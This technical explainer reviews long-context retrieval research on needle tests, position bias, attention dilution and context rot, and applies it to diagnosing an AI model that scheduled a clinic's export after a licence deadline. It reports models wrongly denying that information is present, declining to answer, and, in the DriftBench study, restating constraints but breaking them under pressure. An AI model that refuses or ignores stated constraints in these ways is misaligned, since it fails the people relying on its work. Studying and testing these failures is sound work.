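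Small models do badly at this. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 37% of NoLiMa questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of text and 17% with 32,000. Qwen3-4B fell from 31% to 4%. On a more conventional question-answering task, both models still scored above 75% at 32,000 tokens. A model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is will fail a question that depends on it at any length, so missing knowledge can't explain the decline. Much larger models may do better, so the figures are most useful for comparing the two kinds of question.

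Passages that resemble the question make the task even harder. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that distractors chosen for this resemblance lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did, and that the gap grew as the number of passages increased. The clinic's plan contains many such passages, because every page that discusses the export resembles a question about its date.

A model can also answer correctly by guessing, so *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to require the model to cite the needle as well as answer the question. The manager can do the same by asking for the exact sentence that supports each answer and searching the plan for it.

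### Several needles, near-identical needles and chains

RULER, a collection of tests that Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, made the needle test harder in other ways. *RAT* (2025) describes versions in which the needle is a long random identifier, or in which the text contains several similar pairs of names and values and the model needs only one. RULER also includes a tracing test, in which one line gives a variable a value, later lines pass that value on to other variables, and the model has to list every variable that ends up with it. In the clinic's case, the model has to follow a short chain of this kind, from the licence to the records to the export.

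GraphWalks, which Anthropic has used to evaluate its models, relies entirely on chains. The context lists many links between points in a network, and the model has to find, for example, the points a certain number of steps from a given start. Each link is easy to find on its own, but the model can't tell which one it needs until it has followed the one before.

MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, tests whether a model can tell near-identical needles apart. In a long conversation, the user makes the same request several times (sometimes eight), such as for a poem about a particular animal, and the model has to reproduce one specific reply, say the third. OpenAI's version scores how closely the output matches the right text, so a score of 96% is an average similarity and doesn't mean that 96% of the answers were perfect.

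The newest models do very well on it. These are OpenAI's own results for the version with eight needles:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |

OpenAI reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so a model may do worse in everyday use with less effort. In the table on OpenAI's launch page, the columns for Claude and Gemini models are empty, and MRCR is the only long-context test. A search in October 2026 found no comparable scores for Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, although their developers may have published some.

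A newer model isn't always better at finding things in long documents. At one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. But with the next model, Opus 4.7, scores fell from 91.9% to 59.2% at 256,000 tokens and from 78.3% to 32.2% at one million, even though coding scores rose, according to the website All Things How, which cites Anthropic's system card. Anyone who depends on this ability should repeat their tests after an upgrade.

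Given Astra's results, a leading model is unlikely to fail to report the licence date from a plan of only 20,000 tokens. The results don't show whether it would notice that the date limits the export, because requests in MRCR specify exactly which text to reproduce, while the manager's request didn't mention page 17.

### When finding takes reasoning

The question "What limits the export date?" is harder than "When does the licence end?", partly because the model has to judge passages rather than match words. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured this difficulty with lists of invented students. GPT-4o always found the one student from a particular university in a list of 100. It also always found the one student whose grade average fell within a certain range when the list had four students,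 but it did so in only 92% of tests with ten students and 30% with 100.

The model could tell whether a number lay within a range, so the difficulty came from making 100 of these judgements before writing a short answer. Yu and colleagues also examined the model's internal vectors layer by layer and found that information about the right answer appeared in later layers for range questions than for direct ones, at about the same layer as in an arithmetic problem.

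Telling GPT-4o to think step by step, without telling it to check every student, raised accuracy on the list of 100 only from 30% to 37%. Telling it to check every student in turn raised accuracy to 100%, but its output grew from about 12 tokens to about 1,500. When ten of the 100 students came from the same university, GPT-4o never listed all ten without such instructions. It listed all ten in 20% of tests when it checked each student, and in 90% when it also kept a running list of the matches.

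Yu and colleagues put the number of steps needed at

$$N+\frac{n^2+n}{2}$$

where *N* is the number of items and *n* is the number of matches. The first term is one check per item. The second is the cost of rewriting the list of matches each time it grows, since 1 + 2 + … + *n* equals (*n*² + *n*)/2. For ten matches among 100 students, that makes 155 steps.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current reasoning models often work through such steps without being told to. But they may skip some, so it's worth testing whether the instruction helps. If the clinic's model misses the licence when asked what limits the export, the manager can ask it to go through the plan page by page and write for each page whether anything on it restricts the date. If it then finds the licence, it can recognise the limit but didn't check enough of the plan the first time.

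### Short passages are harder to find

The licence sentence is only about 25 tokens long, which may itself be a disadvantage. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, asked seven models questions whose answers were in a short, medium or long passage among roughly 20,000 tokens of other text, about the length of the clinic's plan. The short passage contained just enough to answer the question, and the longer ones added supporting material. On biomedical questions, the models did better with longer passages:

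| Model | Short passage | Long passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 92% |

When Bianchi and colleagues gave these models only the short passage, they answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. The short passages therefore contained enough information, but the models failed to pick it out when distractors were added. The distractors were on similar topics to the questions, which makes the test more realistic than one that hides a sentence about a sandwich in unrelated text. An unfavourable position also reduced accuracy more for short passages than for long ones.

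The experiment doesn't show that length itself makes the difference. In Bianchi and colleagues' biomedical example, the long passage contains the answer three times, twice in database rows and once in a sentence, while the short one contains it once. Repetition may have helped as much as length. Longer passages also made up a larger share of the whole text, which the paper lists as a limitation. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive. Still, the result fits the clinic's case, because a plan may have a page on label colours and only one sentence on the licence.

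### Noticing what is missing

The manager might try to catch the mistake by giving the model the plan and the finished schedule and asking whether the schedule leaves anything out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this task by removing about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to program code, then giving models the original and the shortened version and asking which lines were missing. The models did poorly, even though the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

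The F1 score combines how many of the missing lines a model names with how many of the lines it names are really missing. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged an F1 of 71%. No model scored above 40% on code. Mixtral-8x7B, which had a perfect score on an ordinary needle test of the same length, scored 15%. These scores are from mid-2025, and several generations of models have come out since.

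Adding lines instead of removing them made the task far easier. Three models scored about 99.5% when asked to find lines from *Harry Potter* inserted into the same poems. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because attention works by matching queries to keys, and a gap has no tokens and therefore no key. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a marker wherever a line was missing, which supports their explanation. But the marker also shows the model exactly where to look, so the improvement doesn't prove the explanation is right.

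If the manager wants the model to check the schedule, a specific question such as "Which conditions in the plan restrict the export date, and does the schedule meet each of them?" is therefore better than a general one such as "Is anything missing?" The general question relies on the model to notice a gap without being told what to look for.

### When a warning makes a model deny what is there

Sometimes a model says a document doesn't mention a fact that is plainly in it. An instruction not to make things up may be one cause. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested this by planting invented facts in a text based on Balzac's novels. The questions covered facts in the text, conclusions that follow from those facts, and things the text doesn't mention. In half the tests, the prompt told the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was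 absent, and ended with "Don't make it up."

The table shows the results at each model's maximum context length, first without the warning and then with it.

| Model and length | Facts in the text | Conclusions from the facts | No invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 million tokens | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| GPT-5-mini, 272,000 tokens | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
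| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175,000 tokens | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 128,000 tokens | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

The warning made GPT-5-mini invent fewer answers, but it also made the model miss many facts that were in the text. Averaged over all lengths, the loss on these facts was only about six percentage points. The warning made little difference to the other three models. A score for not inventing answers can mislead, because a model that always answers "not mentioned" would get 100%.

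Claude Haiku 4.5 has a different weakness. It reported 68% of the stated facts but drew the right conclusion in only 48% of cases, with or without the warning. A test that asked only for stated facts would have overestimated how well the model could use them.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili make a stronger claim about facts clustered near the middle of the text. With one such arrangement, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on stated facts fell from 60% to 0% when they added the warning, and they suggest that its safety filters misclassify clusters of evidence as noise. But each figure comes from only ten questions answered in a single output, and in another clustered arrangement the model scored 0% even without the warning.

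The clinic's manager should check whether the standing instructions contain such a warning. If they do, and the model denies that the plan mentions a licence, the manager should remove the warning and ask again. If the model then gives the date, it could find the sentence all along.

### Three questions about the clinic's plan

The manager can now test the model with three questions, each of which needs more than the last:

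- **When does the licence for the old system end?** The question shares its main words with page 17, so the model can answer by copying.
- **What limits the date of the export?** The question doesn't mention the licence. The model has to find the sentence and work out that it applies to the export.
- **Can the export take place on 7 July?** The model has to find the limit and compare it with a particular date.

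The test should use the exact context that produced the wrong schedule, with the same reasoning settings and only the final request replaced. Each question should have its own session. Otherwise, the answer to the first question repeats "30 June" in the context just before the second question, which depends on that date. Asking for the sentence that supports each answer also helps.

Two extra questions guard against lucky answers. One is whether the export can take place on 24 June, since a model that says no to every date would otherwise appear to pass. The other is about something the plan doesn't contain, such as the supplier's telephone number, and shows whether the model invents an answer.

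A few runs aren't enough to rule out an occasional failure. A model that fails 26% of the time will still get ten out of ten right about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. Even after 50 correct runs out of 50, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The table assumes that one answer to each question is clearly the most common.

| When does the licence end? | What limits the export? | Is 7 July possible? | Likely meaning |
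|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or none | No mention of the licence | Yes | The model can't find the sentence even when the question shares its words |
| 30 June | No mention of the licence | Yes | It can find the sentence but doesn't connect it with the export |
| 30 June | No mention of the licence | No, because of the licence | It makes the connection only when a specific date prompts it to check |
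| 30 June | The licence, until 30 June | Yes | It knows the limit but doesn't apply it to the date |
| 30 June | The licence, until 30 June | No, because of the licence | It can find and apply the constraint when asked, so the cause lies elsewhere |

If the model can't answer even the question about the licence, the manager should move the sentence or shorten the plan to see whether position or length is the cause. If it fails only when it has to connect the licence to the export, moving the sentence may not help much. She can test this by adding "so the export must finish by then" to the licence sentence and asking again what limits the export. A correct answer would suggest that the model had failed to make the connection, although the longer sentence might also have been easier to find.

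A "no" to 7 July counts as a pass only if the model gives the right reason. It might reject the date because the plan has staff training that week, and a simple count of answers would miss that mistake. If all three answers are right for the right reasons and the schedule still uses 7 July, the manager has to compare what the model can repeat with what it does.

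## Test whether position or length changes the result

Even when a constraint is in the context word for word, it can have less influence because of where it appears or how much text surrounds it. The clinic's manager can test for both by moving the licence sentence or cutting unrelated pages, since neither changes what the plan requires. If the model then gets the export date right more often, position or length is at least part of the cause.

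### Six versions of the plan

The manager makes six versions of the plan and sends each one to the model many times, always in a new session with the same request and settings. A run passes if the export finishes by 30 June.

| Version | Where the licence sentence stands | Surrounding text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In its usual paragraph on page 17 | Whole plan | 20,000 |
| Start | In its own paragraph below the title | Whole plan | 20,000 |
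| Middle | In its own paragraph, halfway through | Whole plan | 20,000 |
| End | In its own paragraph, as the last line | Whole plan | 20,000 |
| Short | In its own paragraph, halfway through | Only the pages the schedule needs | 5,000 |
| Padded | In its own paragraph, halfway through | The same pages, with unrelated prose before and after them | 20,000 |

Start, Middle and End differ only in where the sentence is placed. The original is the control, because a sentence in its own paragraph may be easier to notice in any position. If Middle does much better than the original, the sentence was easy to miss inside the old paragraph.

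Comparing Short and Padded with Middle separates the effect of length from the effect of content. If Short passes more often than Middle but Padded does not, length is the likely cause. If both pass more often than Middle, something on the removed pages was competing with the licence sentence.

A compliance rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 runs per version, and about 22 with 20 runs. At 50 runs each, a difference between 10 and 25 passes is very unlikely to be chance, but a difference between 20 and 25 easily could be. Running all six versions 50 times each uses a little over five million input tokens. If that costs too much, it's better to drop some versions than to cut the number of runs.

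Before cutting pages, the manager has to check that the schedule doesn't depend on them. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that text in the middle can be necessary even when it is hard for a model to use. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B scored 16 when the test software cut the middle out of long documents to fit 16,000 tokens, and 24 when the limit was 128,000.

Position also means position in the context, which may differ from the page number. If the manager pasted the plan at the start of a chat and 60,000 tokens of discussion followed, page 17 is only about 14% of the way into the context.

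### The 2023 experiment

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this kind, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. With each question, the model received 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search system had ranked as most relevant to the question. The researchers moved the answer passage within the list and changed nothing else.

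Accuracy was usually highest when the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given no passages. It could do worse than with no passages when the answer was in the middle of 20 or 30. Twenty passages fitted into about 4,000 tokens, a fifth of the length of the clinic's plan.

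A second test gave the model a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Putting the question before the list as well as after it made scores on this test almost perfect, probably because the model could then process each pair after reading the question. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages.

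Position seems to have mattered more than length in these data. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalysed 40 of the questions for one model. When the right passage came first, going from 10 passages to 30 made almost no difference.

### What newer models show

The U shape hasn't held up as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models did best with text near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried 11 positions with 18 models and found no notable difference between positions on its needle test.

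The task can reverse the curve. In *MGAL* (2026), models did best at the edges when they had to supply a word or a paragraph, but most did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. The researchers think the models relied on surface cues in the sentence task, such as shared words, so the result doesn't show that they understood the middle better. Either way, the manager can't assume that page 17 is a bad place for her sentence.

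Some recent models still show very large position effects. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, by placing a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text. The other text was maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news. Each combination used 50 problems.

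The table shows the share of problems that the four newest models solved at 64,000 tokens, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle.

| Model | Among solved problems | Among unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% |

The surrounding text mattered as much as the position. When that text was solved problems, an older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When it was ordinary prose, the model solved 98% at the end and 100% in the middle. Only the five older models were tested with ordinary prose. At 64,000 tokens, three of them did about equally well in both positions, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points.

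Many of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem. Among the older models, this was true of 76% of errors when the problem to be solved was in the middle and 22% when it was at the end, where most matches were probably coincidences between small whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues accept that they may have found a narrower effect, in which unanswered questions interfere with the one the model is supposed to answer.

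They also put a second copy of the problem at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, it did so for only two of the four older models they tested. A second copy in the middle was less reliable, raising MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70% but leaving Qwen2.5-7B at 4%. The copy at the end is more recent, repeats the problem and makes it more salient, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these helped.

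The clinic's request is already at the end, so this experiment doesn't reproduce the manager's case. But the deadlines in the plan surround the licence date with similar material, much as the maths problems surrounded the target, so she may see a bigger position effect than in a needle test with unrelated text.

### Why the ends have an advantage

Two features of the transformer favour the start and end of the context even before training. One is the causal mask, which lets a token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the first layer, the second token takes in information from the first. In the next layer, a later token can get information about the first token directly or through the second. Early tokens therefore have more routes to the end of the context than later ones, and the number of routes grows with every layer.

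The other feature is the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward alongside whatever attention adds. This helps the last token most, because the model uses that token's vector to predict the next one.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates both effects for a simplified model in which every token gives equal attention to itself and everything before it. That is roughly how a model with random weights behaves. For four tokens, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. This is each token's share of the influence on the last token's vector:

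| Simplified model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, with half of each vector carried forward | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

After the first layer, token 1 makes up all of the first token's vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. In the second layer, the last token takes a quarter of its information from each of these four vectors, so token 1's share is ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52, or 52%. Carrying half of each vector forward unchanged produces the U-shaped curve.

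For a long context and *H* layers of attention alone, Chowdhury derives the influence of text at position *x*, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end:

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With four layers, text 1% of the way in has about 16 times an equal share, while text on page 17 of a 30-page plan has only 3% of an equal share. The residual stream raises the share for text in the middle, but it remains lower than at either end.

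Chowdhury also measured how much a small change at each position affected the last vector in an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B. The results closely matched the predicted U-shaped curve. The trained version had the same overall shape, but with spikes at the boundaries between documents.

Position encodings, which give attention heads information about how far apart two tokens are, can add to the advantage of recent text. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to that distance. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the score of a token 8,000 places back drops by 8, which divides its weight by about 3,000 compared with an equally good match nearby. RoPE, another common method, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the score depends on the distance between them.

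In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine the mask, the residual stream and position encodings in one theory. For each trained model, they estimate how much attention adds at each layer relative to what the residual stream carries forward. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory with attention alone.

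### Where the accounts disagree

The attention-only theory comes from *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), which proved that the first token eventually ends up with all the influence as layers are added. Real models don't behave like this. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the total amount that attention adds across all layers. If that total stays finite, later tokens keep some influence. If every layer adds the same fixed share, as in Chowdhury's model, the first token still ends up with all the influence as the number of layers approaches infinity.

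Researchers disagree more sharply about position encodings. Chowdhury found almost the same curve in untrained models with and without RoPE, and says that people who try to flatten position encodings misunderstand the problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that encodings favouring nearby tokens increase the influence of recent text. Both findings can be right, because an untrained model hasn't yet learned any queries and keys that RoPE could favour or penalise. Chowdhury's criticism therefore goes further than the evidence, and elsewhere in the paper Chowdhury denies claiming that changing RoPE is useless.

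Training data also affects how well a model uses information in the middle of a long text. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Hunyuan-A13B had the most trouble predicting answers when the needle (the information it had to find) was 30 to 80% of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Further training on long texts greatly reduced this weakness. The architecture may make the middle harder to use at first, but it doesn't determine how well the model will use the middle after training.

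None of these theories can predict the clinic's result, because they describe average influence by position, whereas a trained attention head can pick out a particular sentence because its content matches the query. Chowdhury says that the measured influence doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy.

### Attention sinks

Many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, but it can't take in information from any of them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key vector points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives the token a high attention score even though the vector has a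 small magnitude.

A sink may be useful because attention weights have to add up to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and weight on the first token adds little because that token's value vector is small. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that models learn to use the sink to keep the tokens' vectors from blending too much. Other researchers, whose work *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews, think the sink also carries information about the whole input.

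Chowdhury traces attention sinks to the causal mask instead. But every head in Chowdhury's calculation spreads its attention evenly, so the calculation doesn't explain why a trained head gives most of its weight to one token.

For the manager, an attention sink is mainly another reason not to trust pictures of attention weights. The first token is usually a marker or part of the standing instructions, so its high weight doesn't mean the model will pay special attention to a sentence at the top of the plan.

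### How length dilutes attention

Length can weaken a sentence wherever it stands, because each added token takes a share of the same total. Suppose one token scores 8 and all the others score 0. In a context of *n* tokens, its attention weight is

$$w=\frac{e^8}{e^8+n-1}$$

This gives a weight of about 0.75 for 1,000 tokens, 0.13 for 20,000 and 0.03 for 100,000. The token would need a score of about 12.6 to keep a weight of 0.75 at 100,000 tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the required lead over the other tokens grows with the logarithm of the length.

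Something similar happens in real models. *LaPA²* (2025) measured how much attention a fixed opening passage received while a model wrote a long text. The passage's total share of attention fell roughly in inverse proportion to the text's length.

In a real head, though, the other tokens rarely all score 0. If the 19,999 other tokens in the clinic's plan scored −5, the important token would have a weight of 0.96 instead of 0.13. If 100 of them scored 7 and the rest 0, its weight would be only 0.02. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves more generally that how sharply a head can focus depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. A hundred other dates in the plan could therefore lower the important token's weight more than thousands of words about something else.

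Developers can also change the calculation. Some models multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length, though *AdaRoPE* (2026) finds that different heads need different factors. Sparse attention leaves most tokens out of the calculation. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in very large collections to dilution, and tests both kinds of remedy. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) lists other forms of attention that avoid the problem because their weights don't have to sum to 1.

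A model also has many attention heads, and one that still attends strongly to the relevant text may be enough. At a million tokens, the formula gives a weight of only 0.003, yet GPT-6 Astra reproduces the right text almost perfectly in OpenAI's retrieval test at close to that length. Dilution does affect long contexts, but it can't by itself explain the wrong export date in a plan of 20,000 tokens.

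### When length hurts without distraction

A longer text usually contains more distractors too, so it's hard to tell whether the length or the distractors make a model perform worse. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence needed to solve each problem and the question. The four tasks were adding up three of 50 listed numbers, school maths, multiple-choice questions and writing code.

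In separate runs, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and only word-for-word recitations counted as correct. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on these problems still fell from 63% to 39%. The other tasks are less clear-cut. On the addition task, accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, but perfect recitations also fell, from 100% to 83%, so "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title is a little too strong.

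They then made the filler less and less distracting. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Filler | Addition | Maths | Multiple choice | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Blank spaces between evidence and question | 48 | 7 | 20 | 32 |
| Blank spaces before both, with evidence next to the question | 20 | 7 | 19 | 18 |
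| Masked filler between evidence and question | 50 | 20 | 21 | 50 |

Masking means that the model can't attend to the filler. Dilution can't explain the losses in that row, because the model shares its attention among the same tokens as in the short version. The only difference is that the question is 30,000 positions further from the evidence, which points to position encodings or to too little training on such distances. In the row above it, the distance doesn't change, but the model can attend to the blank tokens. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, but distance could explain the result in the masked row, and dilution could explain the one in the row above. They didn't test masked filler placed before the evidence, which would have ruled out both.

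Larger models did much better with blank filler. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths and at most about 3 on the other tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths. But Claude lost 68 points on multiple choice, falling to about 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude probably often failed to give a valid answer. The Claude results contain two identical rows for different tasks, which looks like a misprint. These models are at least a year and a half old, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

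### Context rot

Chroma's study popularised the term "context rot" for the loss of reliability as a model's input grows. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it sells retrieval software, which selects passages so that a model receives a shorter context. But it published its code, and its main finding agrees with independent work.

Chroma ran the needle tests on each of the 18 models at eight text lengths. Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning. One distractor lowered scores, and four lowered them further. All 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma doesn't know why, and says its study doesn't explain the mechanism behind any of the losses.

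Another test used 306 questions about past conversations. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Turning on a model's reasoning mode raised its scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the chat history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did. This test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the full history also contained distractors and the models had to find the relevant parts themselves.

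Chroma asked models to copy up to 10,000 words that were all the same except for one, such as "apples" in a long row of "apple". Even at this simple task, the models made more mistakes as the row grew. They placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning, so position mattered here, unlike in Chroma's needle test.

### Reciting the evidence first

If length is the problem, the model can first copy out what it needs and then work from the copy. Du and colleagues asked the model to copy the relevant passages word for word, then gave it only those passages and the question in a new context.

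With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose without any filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so not all of the gain came from offsetting the effect of the filler. GPT-4o gained less. On the harder of two question-answering tasks, it improved from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, and by about 2 points at 128,000.

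The clinic's manager can use the same two steps as a test. She first asks the model to copy every sentence in the plan that lists a task or limits when a task can happen, then searches the copy for the licence sentence. If it's missing, the model failed to identify it as relevant, and a shorter context can't help because the second request won't contain the sentence. If it's there, she starts a new session with only the copied text and asks for the schedule. If the export date is now usually right, the length of the plan, or something else in it, was probably causing the model to ignore the condition.

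## Compare what the model can repeat with what it does

A model may state the licence condition correctly and still write a schedule that breaks it. If the clinic's manager asks the model only when the licence ends, a correct answer can falsely reassure her. She learns more by asking for the condition and the schedule in separate copies of the same session and counting how often the model states the condition correctly but breaks it in the schedule.

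### Two copies of one session

The test has four steps.

1. The manager runs the session up to the point just before she asks for the schedule, and makes two copies of it.
2. In the first copy, she asks the model to list every condition in the plan that limits when a task can happen. This is the recall test. The question shouldn't mention the licence, because the request for the schedule doesn't mention it either.
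3. In the second copy, she asks for the schedule in exactly the words she used originally.
4. She marks both answers. The recall test counts as passed only if the model gives the date and says that the records become unreadable after it. The schedule passes if the export finishes by 30 June.

The two requests need separate copies because the first answer would make the model more likely to use the date in the second. The three questions about the plan needed separate sessions for the same reason.

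Suppose she repeats this with 100 fresh sessions and gets these invented results:

| | Export finishes by 30 June | Export finishes later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition restated correctly | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Condition wrong or missing | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

In 61 of the 100 sessions, the model could state the condition and broke it anyway, so the true rate is probably between 51% and 70%. If most of the failures had been in the bottom row instead, she would go back to the tests for a missing or hard-to-find sentence.

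Some of the 31 sessions in the top left cell may have met the deadline by chance. To check, the manager deletes the licence sentence and asks for 100 more schedules. If 30 of those also finish the export by 30 June, the sentence has hardly any effect on the date, although the model can recite it 92% of the time.

She needs 100 separate sessions because each one develops a little differently. If she copied a single saved session 200 times, every answer would be an independent draw from the same text. The totals would still be useful, but pairing a particular recall answer with a particular schedule would be meaningless.

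### DriftBench

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, ran a large version of this test, called DriftBench. It uses 38 short briefs for research projects. Each brief has an aim, between five and eight hard constraints, and a list of things the project must not include. Seven models turned the briefs into research proposals under four conditions:

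- **Single request:** the model writes one proposal.
- **Neutral:** there are six turns, and in the middle four the user says only "Continue."
- **Pressure:** there are six turns, and the user asks for a more novel idea, a stronger design and an extra component.
- **Checkpoints:** the user applies the same pressure, but also asks the model to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns.

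Running every combination twice would give 2,128 runs, but 12 failed, leaving 2,116. The model's standing instructions were to keep track of the constraints and refuse any change that would break one.

After each of the first five turns, the software copied the session and asked the model in the copy to repeat the constraints word for word, so the answers never entered the main session. The brief containing the constraints stayed in the context throughout, whereas compaction may have removed the constraints in the OpenClaw case. The longest session filled only 6.3% of the model's context window.

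The models restated the briefs with an average accuracy of 97.3% in the last recall test. Most of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers hit a length limit. With a higher limit, it scored 100%.

A second model then judged each final proposal on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the proposal fully and explicitly respects every hard constraint. Kruthof calls the main measure the knows-but-violates rate:

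$$\text{KBV}=\frac{\text{runs with recall of at least 80\% and a score below 4}}{\text{all runs}}$$

The table shows this rate under pressure, with about 76 runs per model. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the same proposals. For the last column, Opus checked each constraint separately.

| Model | KBV, Opus as judge | KBV, GPT-5.4 as judge | Share of constraints not fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
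| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The rates are high partly because a run counts if even one constraint is doubtful. Llama's rate was 93.4%, but on average it fell short on only about one constraint in six or seven. The models in the table are also a generation or more behind the newest ones.

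GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate under both judges, but the judges disagreed about which model was worst. An earlier version of the paper ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 worst, with a rate of 99%, but Kruthof has since withdrawn that claim.

### What the judges counted as a violation

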